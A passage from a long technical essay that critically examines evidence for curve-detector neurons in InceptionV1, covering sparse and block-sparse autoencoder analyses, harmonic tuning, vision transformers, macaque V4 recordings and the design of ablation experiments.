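This might suggest that the autoencoder for 3b should have found a few very broad curve features, but Gorton found narrow ones. The path in 3b has higher harmonics that take it out of the plane of a flat circle, and these let a weighted sum of activations respond to a narrow range of orientations without a threshold. A single curve neuron is the simplest such sum, and doubling all the activations doubles its response without widening it. Tiling may therefore still be possible in 3b even though curves vary in strength.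 Michaud and colleagues did not know how such ripples into extra dimensions would affect their result.

They also trained an autoencoder on 3b itself, with 7,680 directions. A meaningful fraction of these pointed almost the same way as their nearest neighbour, as tiling would produce. But duplication could also explain this, because the penalty is the same for one feature at a strength of 10 as for two identical features at 5. Their measurement also covered every direction in the layer, so it doesn't show how many of the close neighbours were curve features.

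Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed group of directions contains the entire manifold and is active at every point on it. In shattering, different regions activate almost entirely different directions. In dilution, the active groups overlap, but many directions are redundant and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

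They found mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. They trained five types of autoencoder on one of its layers and studied manifolds for concepts such as years and days of the week. For each manifold, they added features one at a time and measured how well the selected features reconstructed it. Accuracy kept improving until the number of features was well above the manifold's linear dimension. Some features fired for a limited range of years, while others fired for years ending in a particular digit.

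These results come from a language model, so they show only what autoencoders can do to a manifold, not what Gorton's did. But they suggest a test for the curve features. Tiles can fit almost anywhere on a circle, so autoencoders trained from different random starting points might place them at different orientations. Bhalla and colleagues give this as one reason why repeated training runs often produce different features. If the gap-filling features in 3b appeared at the same orientations in every run, they would look more like separate features. That still wouldn't be conclusive, because the existing neurons could cause the tiles to have the same orientations in each run.

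### One block for every orientation

A block-sparse featurizer, the method that Fel and colleagues used, replaces single directions with small subspaces called blocks:

**x** ≈ **z**₁*D*₁ + **z**₂*D*₂ + …

Each *D* contains several directions, and each **z** is a list of coordinates, which can be positive or negative. The length of **z** shows how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates show which variety of it. For a curve block, the length would give the strength of the curve and the coordinates its orientation.

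In the version used for InceptionV1, the directions within a block are perpendicular to each other. The program projects an activation onto every block and multiplies all the coordinates by one learned constant. It then keeps a fixed number of blocks, those whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the coordinates of the others to zero.

Fel and colleagues justify the approach with a statistical model in which each block is active independently with a small probability, and its coordinates can fall anywhere within a ball with equal probability. If the data also contain random noise, the most probable explanation of an activation minimizes

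½|**x** − Σ**z***D*|² + λ × (number of active blocks)

An active block adds the same penalty whatever its coordinates are. An ordinary autoencoder does not group directions into blocks, so it can reduce its penalty by assigning different directions to different parts of a manifold. According to Fel and colleagues, this is why it breaks up a curved manifold.

The model assumes that each concept lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The researchers tested it on data that satisfied this assumption, made by adding together four of 128 known objects at a time. Half the objects were single directions and half were manifolds such as circles and spheres. The matching block typically reconstructed between 93% and 97% of an object's variance. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed about 53%, even when allowed as many directions as the object needed. These results show that blocks work well when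 the assumption holds, but not that it holds in InceptionV1.

Applied to InceptionV1, the method produced one 16-dimensional block that stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Individual neurons and ordinary autoencoder features each responded to only part of the circle of orientations. Fel and colleagues concluded that these neurons and features gave "a fractured view of a unified manifold", and that autoencoders produced many curve features only as an artefact of the autoencoder method.

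The size of the block weakens this evidence. The ten curve neurons span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block could contain them all. It would then respond at every orientation even if the neurons represented ten separate features. Training might well put separate features in the same block if they often fired together, because one block could then replace several. Curve detectors for different orientations can fire together when a small round object fits inside their shared receptive field.

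Fel and colleagues chose 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see how many the block would use. That makes sense for studying harmonics, but a smaller block that still covered the circle would be better evidence of a compact manifold. They compared block sizes for DINOv3, a newer image model, and found that blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. They report no such comparison for the curve family.

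The connected loop inside the block adds little evidence of its own, since projecting any closed path onto a subspace gives another closed path.

### Harmonics and tuning width

To see how the block represents orientation, Fel and colleagues rotated a drawn curve and divided the block's response into harmonics. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Since harmonics can describe any periodic response, including noise, they also ran two null tests to see what the analysis would produce without the structure they were looking for.

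In one test, they passed only the first harmonic of the network's response through the block. In the other, they added random noise with the same total variance as the harmonics they had removed. The table shows the results alongside two ideal families of Gaussian tuning curves, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

| Response | First harmonic | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
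| Network's raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Null test: first harmonic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null test: first harmonic and noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Ideal family, 36-degree bumps | 74% | 23% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Ideal family, 20-degree bumps | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The second and third harmonics come from the network's response to the drawn curves. The test without noise shows that the block did not create them, and the test with noise shows that random variation did not either, because noise spreads evenly over the 900 harmonics that 1,800 sampled angles can distinguish.

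Exceeding the noise is weak evidence for a claim about manifolds, though. Any reasonably smooth response has most of its variance in the low harmonics, so nearly any set of neurons with smooth tuning curves would pass this test. A more demanding test is whether the harmonics exceed those that a family of ordinary curve detectors would produce.

The ideal family with 36-degree bumps matches the block's second harmonic, which has about 31% as much variance as the first in both. The third harmonic has about 20% as much variance as the first in the block, but only about 4% in the ideal family. Narrower tuning, or tuning curves with steeper sides, could explain the excess. Uneven spacing doesn't explain it, because moving a neuron's preferred orientation shifts the phase of its harmonics but leaves their sizes unchanged. A family of identical bumps therefore has the same share of variance in each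 harmonic however unevenly it is spaced.

The raw response is much closer to the ideal family with 20-degree bumps. The main difference is in the second harmonic, which is 26% in the network and 30% in the ideal family. The comparison is rough because the real neurons differ in strength and width, and the raw response may include neurons outside the family. But it suggests that fairly narrow curve detectors could produce most of the observed harmonics without further structure.

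The block also leaves out at least a quarter of the orientation-dependent part of the raw response. Apart from the common constant, the block only projects activations onto its subspace, which can't increase the variance in any harmonic. For the first harmonic's share to rise from 43.6% to 58.9%, the total variance must therefore fall by at least 26%. The shares of 59%, 18% and 12% depend on the subspace that the method found as well as on the network.

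### Do the neurons read from the manifold?

Fel and colleagues claim that the curve neurons all "read from" a single manifold. Taken literally, this would mean that the network represents the manifold first and the neurons then take their values from it. But the neurons in 3b compute their values from 3a, and the activation vector of 3b is a list of those values. The manifold is made up of these values, so the neurons can't also read them from it.

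The phrase could instead mean that each neuron's activation is one coordinate of the path, which is equally true of unrelated neurons. It would be more informative to show that the block's coordinates predict each curve neuron's activation in photographs, including those with several curves, but experiments with drawn curves can't establish this.

A stronger version of the claim is that the next layer, 4a, uses the block as a unit. If so, changing the block's coordinates to match another orientation should affect 4a in much the same way as rotating the curve in the image. Fel and colleagues tried interventions on SDXL, a model that generates images, and found that changing the coordinates of a block for pretzels changed how the generated pretzels looked. They described all their analysis before that experiment, including the work on curves, as "purely statistical".

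They also used the second harmonic to explain an observation from the 2020 article on equivariance. They proposed that some families of curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees because those neurons read from the second harmonic. But the families that Olah and colleagues listed as repeating every 180 degrees were line and edge detectors. A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, which explains the repetition without any curve manifold.

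A response that repeats every 180 degrees can contain any even harmonic, including the fourth and sixth as well as the second. Influence in the opposite direction is also possible, because line detectors respond to parts of some drawn arcs, and those responses would contribute to the layer's even harmonics.

### Neurons, directions or blocks

In an ideal family of ten detectors, the neurons and the harmonics contain the same information, since one can convert the ten responses into harmonics and back without loss. The weights are also easy to describe either way. If the weight between two detectors depends only on the angle between their preferred orientations, each harmonic in one layer contributes only to the same harmonic in the next layer's pre-activations.

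The ReLU is a reason to describe the curve detectors in terms of neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately but mixes the harmonics. The neurons also exist before anyone trains an autoencoder, so an analysis method can't have created their multiplicity. The hand-written network in *Curve Circuits* shows that a description in terms of neurons can be complete enough to build working curve detectors. The main weakness of such a description is that it can't easily account for gaps between neurons or for neurons that respond to two curves.

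Directions handle those cases better because a researcher can follow a curve in one orientation through neuron 359 without also following the other curve it detects. Multiplying the neurons' weights by their shares in a direction gives the direction's connections, at least for the linear part of the calculation. This makes directions useful for tracing circuits even if each one covers only part of a continuous manifold. But the number of directions depends on the autoencoder's settings, so it shouldn't be treated as a count of the features the network has learned.

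Blocks are most useful for questions about the entire family, such as whether a patch contains a curve in any orientation. They can also give shorter descriptions. If a dictionary has 1,000 three-dimensional blocks and ten are active, identifying the active blocks takes about 78 bits, whereas identifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that blocks needed fewer bits than single directions, even after counting the bits for coordinates, errors and the dictionary. They did not publish such a comparison for InceptionV1.

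A block is less convenient for explaining how one orientation contributes to a later feature. Its internal directions are arbitrary, because rotating them and adjusting the coordinates leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To explain why a circle detector responds to arches above its centre and bowls below it, a researcher still has to pick out one direction for arches and another for bowls.

An experiment on photographs could show which description best matches what the network uses. One could remove the curve block's contribution from 3b and measure how much the circle and spiral detectors in 4a change, then repeat this with the ten neurons and with a set of curve directions from a sparse autoencoder. The comparison would have to control for the amount of activation removed, since removing a 16-dimensional block can take away more than removing ten neurons. It would also need random subspaces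 of the same size as a baseline. If removing the block disrupted the circle and spiral detectors more than the other removals did, and left other features alone, that would be evidence that the network uses the subspace as a unit.

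## Do other networks and the visual cortex have the same family?

The ten curve detectors come from a single trained network, InceptionV1, and may be a quirk of that network. If other networks contain the same family, it probably reflects something about photographs or about learning to recognize them.

Most of the published evidence is about whether curve-tuned units exist at all. Finding a few doesn't show that they cover the orientation circle, since a network might have units tuned to curves at only two or three orientations. Even a complete ring of detectors might compute curves differently from InceptionV1, and checking this would require examining the connecting weights.

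### What the Circuits team saw in other models

*Curve Detectors* opens with the claim that every vision model the team had explored in detail contains neurons that detect curves. Olah and colleagues had made much the same claim in *Zoom In*, with pictures of such neurons from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks differ considerably in design. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, VGG19 has sixteen with uniformly small filters, and ResNetV2-50 adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input. The team also reported that a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in networks trained on scenes from Places365, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

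So the curve detectors probably don't come from a peculiarity of InceptionV1's architecture. The Places365 networks suggest that ImageNet's labels aren't needed either. But all of these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs. The team also didn't list every model it had examined, so readers can't tell how many models "every" covers.

Olah and colleagues called their own evidence "anecdotal." They said a proper test would require studying the curve detectors in each network closely enough to rule out features that merely correlate with curves. Two different features can be closely correlated, as a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be. Showing that the circuits match too would require finding corresponding features in several layers of each network, with the same pattern of weights between them.

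The team's claim about equivariance covers more features but is weaker. In December 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had observed at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images. A single pair of detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts would satisfy that description. Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, but one comes from a Places365 model, in which some units differ by camera perspective.

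Other evidence from the equivariance work doesn't fill this gap. Bruintjes and colleagues measured rotation equivariance in six networks, but averaged over all the neurons in a layer. The network with forced rotations learned a curve template, but its design guaranteed the rotated copies.

### The comparison that did not appear

The Circuits team began writing one paper about the curve family, then split it into three, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison of models. The first two became *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits*. The model comparison is not among the nine articles listed in the series.

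Without that third article, the basic facts about the other networks are largely undocumented. The pictures in *Zoom In* don't show how many curve detectors each network has, how evenly the detectors cover the circle of orientations, or whether their weights follow the tangents of a curve.

Comparing the gaps across networks would have been especially useful for finding their cause. Gaps at the same orientations in several networks would suggest that the photographs caused them, while gaps at different orientations would suggest chance during training. Such a study could use the program that drew arcs for InceptionV1, since any image classifier can process the same drawings.

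### Curves in a vision transformer

A later comparison, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, involves a very different kind of network, the vision transformer. It keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image, here 16 pixels wide. Every layer adds to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention passes information between patches, and how much each patch takes from the others depends on the image.

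The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and inspected the resulting features by hand. In the second layer of a transformer trained with class labels, they found curve features and plotted their radial tuning curves. Each feature responded consistently to a particular angle, and together the features spanned the whole circle. These tuning curves are much better evidence than a picture of a single curve-tuned unit, because they directly test whether the features cover all orientations.

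However, the transformer's features are more naturally compared with the autoencoder features that Gorton found in InceptionV1 than with the ten neurons. A complete ring of features shows that the transformer's activations distinguish curve orientations around the circle. It doesn't establish that the transformer has a matching set of separate detectors, because an autoencoder can divide a continuous manifold into separate features.

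The resemblance to InceptionV1 is between directions in the two networks' activations, and the transformer may not have single neurons like 3b:379. In a blind comparison, the researchers rated the autoencoder's features as more interpretable than the transformer's neurons in every layer, and 16 people from outside the field agreed.

The curves may also differ in size. Many early features in the transformer detect patterns within a single patch. One feature for L-shaped corners, for example, fires only when the corner fits inside a patch. Across 16 pixels, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by only about half a pixel, so a feature that relied on one patch would need much tighter curves than the 3b neurons prefer. However, attention could combine evidence from several patches.

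### Do the transformer's circuits match?

The same researchers traced how the transformer computes a later feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. They estimated the importance of a connection from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

*I* = (∂*m*/∂*d*) × (∂*d*/∂*u*) × (*u* − *u*′)

where *m* is the activation of the feature they wanted to explain and *u*′ is the median value of *u* across the dataset. To take invented numbers, suppose a line feature is 3 units above its median. If each unit raises an intermediate curve feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises the final one by 2, the connection's importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

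The researchers found a circuit that begins with colour-contrast features, which combine into a line detector. Line detectors then contribute to a curve detector, and curves and lines together produce the final feature. The researchers considered this circuit mechanistically similar to the curve circuit in InceptionV1, and its stages come in much the same order.

The most distinctive part of the InceptionV1 circuit is the arrangement of its weights along the target curve. The researchers kept the transformer's circuits small by averaging each feature over all the patches, which discards position. Their method therefore couldn't distinguish lines arranged along an arc from the same lines scattered across the image.

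The link between the two curve features is also ambiguous, because part of it could be the same signal carried forward without any new computation. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of what is in one layer is still there in the next. The researchers report that strongly connected features often point in nearly the same direction, and they interpret this as the residual connections preserving features. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the 3b neurons have to compute their values from 3a.

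The researchers also annotated features in every layer of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. But the tuning curves and the curve circuit come from the transformer trained with labels, so they don't show whether a self-supervised network forms the same ring.

### Curvature-tuned neurons in macaque area V4

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that curve detectors had already been found in the animal visual cortex. Much of the relevant work concerns V4, a middle stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. *Visual Shape and Object Perception* (Pasupathy et al., 2018) says that the areas before V4 mainly represent the surface characteristics of an image, and that V4 begins to represent object boundaries explicitly.

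Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, analysed recordings from 109 V4 neurons in two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey looked at a small white spot while Pasupathy and Connor's closed shapes, 366 images including rotations, appeared inside the neuron's receptive field. For most neurons, the researchers showed each image five times, for half a second each time. They calculated the neuron's firing rate from its electrical spikes and subtracted its rate for a blank screen.

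They compared two models of these responses. The contour model describes a shape as a few points around its boundary, each with a curvature κ and an angular position φ around the shape's centre. The predicted response is

*r* = *A* × the largest value of *P*(φ) *C*(κ) among the points

where *P* is a bell-shaped function that peaks at the neuron's preferred position, *C* is another that peaks at its preferred curvature, and *A* sets the overall strength. A neuron might prefer a sharp bulge at the upper right, for example, or a hollow on the left. An extended version also takes account of the curvature on either side of each point.

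The rival model, called the spectral model, adds up how much of the image consists of stripes at each orientation and spacing, ignoring contours and where the stripes fall. It predicts that a neuron will respond equally to a shape and its half-turned copy, such as an arch and a bowl. This is because a half-turn only shifts the light and dark bands within each set of stripes, leaving their orientation, spacing and strength unchanged.

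Most V4 neurons didn't behave this way. For 68 of the 109, responses to half-turned pairs were about as similar as responses to pairs at other rotations. The curvature-tuned neurons resemble the 3b curve detectors in this respect, unlike line detectors, which respond equally to both members of a half-turned pair. For 77 neurons, the extended contour model also predicted responses to new shapes better than the spectral model did. The neurons that best fitted the spectral model mostly preferred shapes with a particular overall orientation, such as horizontal.

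The resemblance to curve detectors is limited because the contour model places each curve relative to the object. An upward-bulging arc can be the bulging top edge of a filled disc or the hollow lower edge of a filled rainbow shape, and a V4 neuron could respond to one and not the other. A 3b arch detector should respond to both, since its response depends little on which side of the curve is filled.

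The recordings also don't show a ring of matched detectors, because the shapes were rotated in steps too coarse to reveal how closely spaced the preferred orientations are, and the researchers fitted the models to each neuron separately. Testing for a family would require finding neurons that prefer the same curvature at different orientations, then checking whether their tuning curves have similar widths.

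### A preference for sharp curves

V4 also seems to favour sharper curves. Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues studied 165 V4 neurons using shapes that began at random and then adapted to each neuron's responses, to try to reduce bias in the choice of stimuli. They found an emphasis on sharp curves, in both bulges and hollows. Simulated V4 populations trained on the outlines of natural objects agreed with the recordings. The researchers suggest that this emphasis makes the code sparse, so that only a small share of neurons respond to any one object.

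InceptionV1's ten detectors respond to fairly gentle arcs, with radii of around 60 pixels. The closest match to the V4 bias may be another family in the same layer, which detects sharp curves that stick out. The Circuits team selected the ten neurons because they detect simple arcs, so a proper comparison would need the distribution of preferred curvatures across the whole layer.

*Efficient Coding of Local 2D Shape* links V4's sensitivity to curvature with the curvatures found in natural shapes. These curvatures follow a power law, so strong curvature is rare, but much more common than a bell curve would predict. The paper's analysis suggests that the V4 population's sensitivity is tuned to carry as much information as possible about such shapes. If so, a brain and an image classifier could both develop curve detectors because they encounter similar outlines, even if they compute curves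 differently.

### The stimulus that resembles combing

*Curve Detectors* cites a macaque neuron as weak evidence of combing in brains. The neuron, also in V4, responded strongly to a circular shape with outward lines. The evidence is weak because it comes from one neuron's response to one image, and the procedure that generated the image may have added some of the detail. The lines were also only on the outside of the circle, whereas combing in InceptionV1 appears on both sides of an arc. Showing the same neuron a plain circle, a circle with outward lines and a circle with inward lines would test whether the lines mattered.

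### What similar tuning says about mechanism

Two systems can have the same tuning but compute it differently. Oleskiw and colleagues acknowledge that their contour model only describes V4 responses and doesn't point to any obvious biological circuit. They also discuss a different model that explained the same recordings about as well. It combines oriented segments and takes the maximum over small changes in position, without ever representing curvature explicitly. So we can't tell from the recordings which model, if either, describes what the neurons compute.

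There is at least one other plausible way to build a curve detector. Kellman, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, describe a model that detects each arc with three Gabor filters placed along a circle. It uses six scales and thirteen levels of curvature at each scale, including zero, and the detectors compete to represent each stretch of contour. The model's results agree well with how people perceive shapes. InceptionV1 also starts with Gabor filters, but it builds lines and early curves before the full curve detectors. Tests with drawn arcs might not distinguish the two designs.

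Comparisons of whole populations provide even less evidence about mechanism. In *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4 and artificial neural networks*, Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026) trained classifiers to identify shapes from activity recorded by 96 electrodes in a young macaque's V4. The classifiers were twice as accurate for natural shapes as for synthetic shapes without natural cues. Some intermediate layers of AlexNet and VGG also showed a modest advantage for natural shapes, and ConvNeXt, a newer network, showed a larger one. A network could share this advantage with V4 without having any individual curve detectors.

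Chen, Srinath and Connor, in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, write that almost nothing is known about the algorithms that produce V4's representation of shape. They analyse artificial networks to find hypotheses about those algorithms that researchers can test in the brain. This approach relies less on the resemblance between the networks and V4 than treating similar tuning as proof of a shared circuit would.

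One such test could look in V4 for the kind of inhibition that InceptionV1's arch detectors receive from early bowl detectors. If V4 works similarly, adding faint bowl-shaped fragments along an arch should reduce an arch-selective neuron's response more than adding faint straight ones. Researchers could run the test without tracing connections between cells. They would need to match the fragments for contrast and length, because neurons in the visual cortex often respond less when anything appears beside their preferred stimulus.

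Olah and colleagues proposed a stricter test of universality, in which researchers would use artificial networks to predict a feature that neuroscientists had not yet seen, and neuroscientists would then find it in the brain. Curve detectors can't pass this test because neuroscientists had already found them. Some neuroscientists suggested to the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a better candidate.

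## What did the combined methods leave untested?

The Circuits team used several kinds of evidence to argue that the neurons detect curves. In its 2020 article on the ten neurons, it wrote, "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big." Olah and colleagues had already listed seven arguments in *Zoom In*, based on optimized images, ImageNet photographs, drawn curves, rotated photographs, the weights into the neurons, the weights out of them and the hand-written network. They thought the arguments together met neuroscientists' standards of evidence. Outside criticism also made the work more rigorous, and they thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about their lack of tuning curves.

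### What the argument needs

Agreement between methods is persuasive because different methods tend to go wrong in different ways. For example, the team would have misjudged 4a:406, the neuron that responds to cups, if they had used only drawn arcs, but they corrected the mistake by using photographs.

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they all test the same claim and each has a real chance of contradicting it if it is false. Whatever misleads one method must also be unlikely to mislead the others.

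The methods differ in how easily they could have produced evidence against the team's claim. If the neuron's peak response had not risen when the team rounded an angle into a curve, that would have counted against a preference for curves. The attribution drawings were a much weaker test, because almost any crop that made the neuron fire would probably have produced a curved drawing.

### The cost of a shared error

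Suppose a test passes with probability 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.09 if it is false. A pass is then 0.9/0.09 = 10 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. If two such tests have independent errors and both pass, the combined ratio is 10 × 10 = 100.

Now suppose that 0.05 of the 0.09 comes from a single artifact that makes every test pass. When the artifact is absent, a test of a false claim passes with probability 0.04/0.95, or about 0.042. The probability that two tests of a false claim both pass is then

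0.05 + 0.95 × 0.042² ≈ 0.052

The probability that both pass if the claim is true is still 0.9², or 0.81, so the ratio is only about 16.

| Tests passed | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, shared artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 10 |

A third pass slightly lowers the ratio, because the artifact guarantees a pass every time, whereas a true claim passes all seven tests only 48% of the time. This decline assumes that tests of a true claim pass independently. But the ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however many tests the researchers run.

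A sceptic who starts with odds of 20 to 1 against the claim should end at 5 to 1 in favour after two independent passes. If the same artifact can affect both tests, the sceptic should still think the claim slightly more likely to be false than true. A further pass on a test that the artifact can't affect would raise the likelihood ratio from 16 to nearly 160, so one such pass gives stronger evidence than any number of passes on tests that share the flaw.

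### How independent were the tests?

More of the evidence uses optimized images than the list of seven arguments shows. The definitions of the hand-labelled classes refer to the optimized image of 3b:379, and the attribution drawings come from the same kind of optimization. The team also used optimized images to label the neurons at both ends of the weights and to match InceptionV1's families with those in the network with forced rotations. If the optimization method adds misleading details to its images, the error could affect all of this evidence.

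The drawn curves and rotated photographs don't depend on optimization, so a flaw in the optimizer couldn't explain why a neuron responds to a plain drawn arc at 24 standard deviations above its average. The methods are independent enough that the team's argument mostly works for the claim that curves excite these neurons.

The same few people also designed most of the tests. Olah ran the early experiments, wrote the artificial network and proposed the hand labelling. Cammarata labelled the crops and proposed the attribution drawings. The team recalled that it "understood the basics of curves at our first glance", so the people designing the later tests already expected to find curves.

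The researchers' expectations could affect what they looked for besides curves, though not whether a neuron fired. Three of the four label classes describe curves, and the fourth, "unrelated", contains everything else. If half of the unrelated crops that made 3b:379 fire had shown fur, the labels would not have revealed it. The drawings covered only arcs, angles and the shapes between them, so both tests could have missed a second function that nobody expected. Agreement between the methods is therefore much weaker evidence for the claim that the neurons respond only to curves than for the claim that curves excite them.

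The choice of neurons also makes it less surprising that they look pure, because the team put the double curve detectors, including one it thought was probably polysemantic, in a separate group. A fairer test would select neurons by a rule set in advance, such as including every neuron in 3b whose response to some drawn arc passes a threshold, and then count how many have a second function.

### A second look at 3b:379

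Researchers outside the Circuits team have since examined the same neuron. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, called it a "purported curve detector" and used attribution to separate what excites it from what inhibits it. For each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, they calculated how much every input from the previous layer contributed to the neuron's central activation. They then added the positive contributions to get *E*⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to get *E*⁻:

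pre-activation ≈ *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

This distinguishes two kinds of photograph that both leave the neuron near zero. In one, *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are both small because the crop contains little more than a uniform patch of colour. In the other, both are large and cancel out.

The photographs that excited the neuron most showed curves in one orientation, and those that inhibited it most showed curves in the opposite orientation, as the Circuits team had found. Some photographs that both strongly excited and strongly inhibited the neuron had an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. This result does not depend on Cammarata's labels or on drawn stimuli, so it makes an error specific to the original team less likely.

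In other photographs, excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different neurons in the previous layer. Hamblin and colleagues found these cases harder to interpret, and they warn that superposition can produce the same pattern. If unrelated features overlap in the previous layer, an image may excite a neuron by accident, and the network may need negative weights to cancel the effect. For example, a texture that has nothing to do with what the neuron detects might still contribute +300 through some inputs and −300 through others. The Circuits team's attribution drawings used absolute values, so they would show both contributions.

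Later work on the whole family is not fully independent of the Circuits team's work. Gorton followed the team's approach to drawing curves, as did Fel and colleagues, who include Cammarata from the team. If that approach gives misleading responses, the error could carry over to the later results.

### What the methods agreed about

Optimized images and drawn curves show what excites a neuron, and the weights into the neuron show how the network computes its response. This evidence doesn't show how much the rest of the network uses the curve detectors.

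Only one of the seven arguments concerns later layers. It is that the main weights out of the curve detectors lead to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. These weights show that the neurons are connected, but not how much the later ones depend on the curve detectors. Suppose a circle detector has a pre-activation of 200 on some photograph, with 80 from curve detectors and 120 from other neurons. It would still fire strongly without the curve detectors.

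The team also built a prototype that uses the curve neurons to trace curves in images. The prototype shows that people can use the information in these neurons, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

None of the seven arguments tests whether later layers use orientation as a coordinate, a single quantity that varies continuously around a circle. The ten neurons could equally provide ten separate signals, each with its own effect on the next layer. The evidence from photographs, drawings and the weights into the neurons would be the same in both cases. The agreement the team found therefore doesn't support the later claim about a manifold.

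### Changing images, neurons and activations

Researchers can intervene at several points between an image and the network's output, and each kind of intervention answers a different question.

| What the researcher changes | What the result can show | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| The image, for example by rotating an arc | What makes a neuron fire | InceptionV1's curve detectors |
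| A neuron, for example by setting its activation to zero | Whether later layers depend on the neuron | A head-and-neck detector in InceptionV1 |
| The position of the activations on a manifold | Whether later layers respond to that position | Blocks in the image generator SDXL |

The experiments with drawn curves change the image, so they provide good causal evidence, but only about the path from the image to the neuron. To learn what the neuron does for the rest of the network, researchers have to change its activation or weights while keeping the image fixed. *Zoom In* itself proposes as a standard that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

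Olah's talk slides give an example involving dog heads rather than curves. InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads through two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other over three layers, then combines them in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. According to one slide, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck causes the network to misclassify animals that face right.

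This is a good kind of test because the account of the circuit predicts which images the network should handle worse. But the slide gives no numbers, and it doesn't show how many right-facing animals the network misclassified, whether left-facing animals were unaffected, or what happened when the team removed some other neuron. *Zoom In* also notes that parts of heads influence the later detectors directly, not only through the two pathways, so the effect may not be large.

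Published experiments that remove the ten curve detectors are hard to find. The team listed circuit editing to ablate, or remove, a neuron's behaviour among the techniques developed in its work on the curve family. It also thought that editing the curve circuits could remove the unwanted perpendicular lines from its traced curves. But its article on the neurons' behaviour includes no results from removing a curve detector.

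Editing the neurons' input weights would test the account of how they work. If inhibition from early detectors of the opposite orientation removes the echoes, deleting those negative weights from InceptionV1 should give the 3b detectors echoes but leave their responses to their preferred curves largely unchanged.

### What a removal test should measure

Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of what the curve detectors do. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one neuron from an image classifier seldom lowers overall accuracy much, but can seriously lower accuracy on some classes. A test of the curve detectors should record accuracy for each class, along with the responses of the circle and spiral detectors in 4a. Those responses would be more direct evidence, because the classifier may also recognize round objects by other cues,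 such as texture.

The closest evidence is about neurons selective for orientation, a simpler preference than curvature. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers harmed classification more than removing unselective ones. This suggests that networks use orientation information, but it doesn't distinguish the role of curves from that of lines and edges.

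The same paper cites a finding that removing two neurons together often does more harm than the effects of removing each alone would suggest. One neuron can partly compensate for the loss of another, so removing them one at a time understates their combined effect. Curve detectors with neighbouring orientations may well compensate for each other in this way. Experiments should therefore remove the ten together as well as one at a time, perhaps along with the double curve detectors.

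The result would also need a comparison, such as the one in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), which switched off class-selective neurons in an audio model and, separately, the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the selective neurons affected classification more. However, it improved accuracy for country and pop music, so removing neurons doesn't always harm performance.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels by how strongly they were associated with one region of an image, the tail of a Birman cat. It then removed them starting from the top of the ranking, starting from the bottom, or in random order. The channels most associated with the tail had more influence on the network's predictions. But removing the least associated channels first also made accuracy fall sharply once most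 of the channels were gone, since removing enough of almost any part of a network will damage it.

Random neurons from 3b would be a minimum comparison for the curve detectors. A better one would use neurons from the same 5 × 5 branch with similar average activations and similarly strong connections to 4a. Otherwise, the curve detectors might seem important only because they are unusually active.

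The results also depend on the method of removal. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways that removal experiments on language models vary. It re-examines three published circuits and finds two of them much less faithful to the model's behaviour than originally reported.

Zero is a natural replacement value for a curve detector, because 3b:379 has an activation of zero in 89% of cases. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average would signal a faint curve at every position. Using activations from another photograph would keep the usual mixture of strong and weak responses, but put the curves in the wrong places. If all three replacements affected the circle detectors similarly, the result would be fairly secure.

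### Moving along a manifold

Removing neurons can show that later layers depend on them, but not that those layers use orientation as a coordinate. Fel and colleagues used a more suitable intervention on SDXL, which generates images from text by removing noise in steps. They prompted it for a picture of a pretzel and, for four steps, held the 16-dimensional pretzel block at a value chosen from activations the block had produced.

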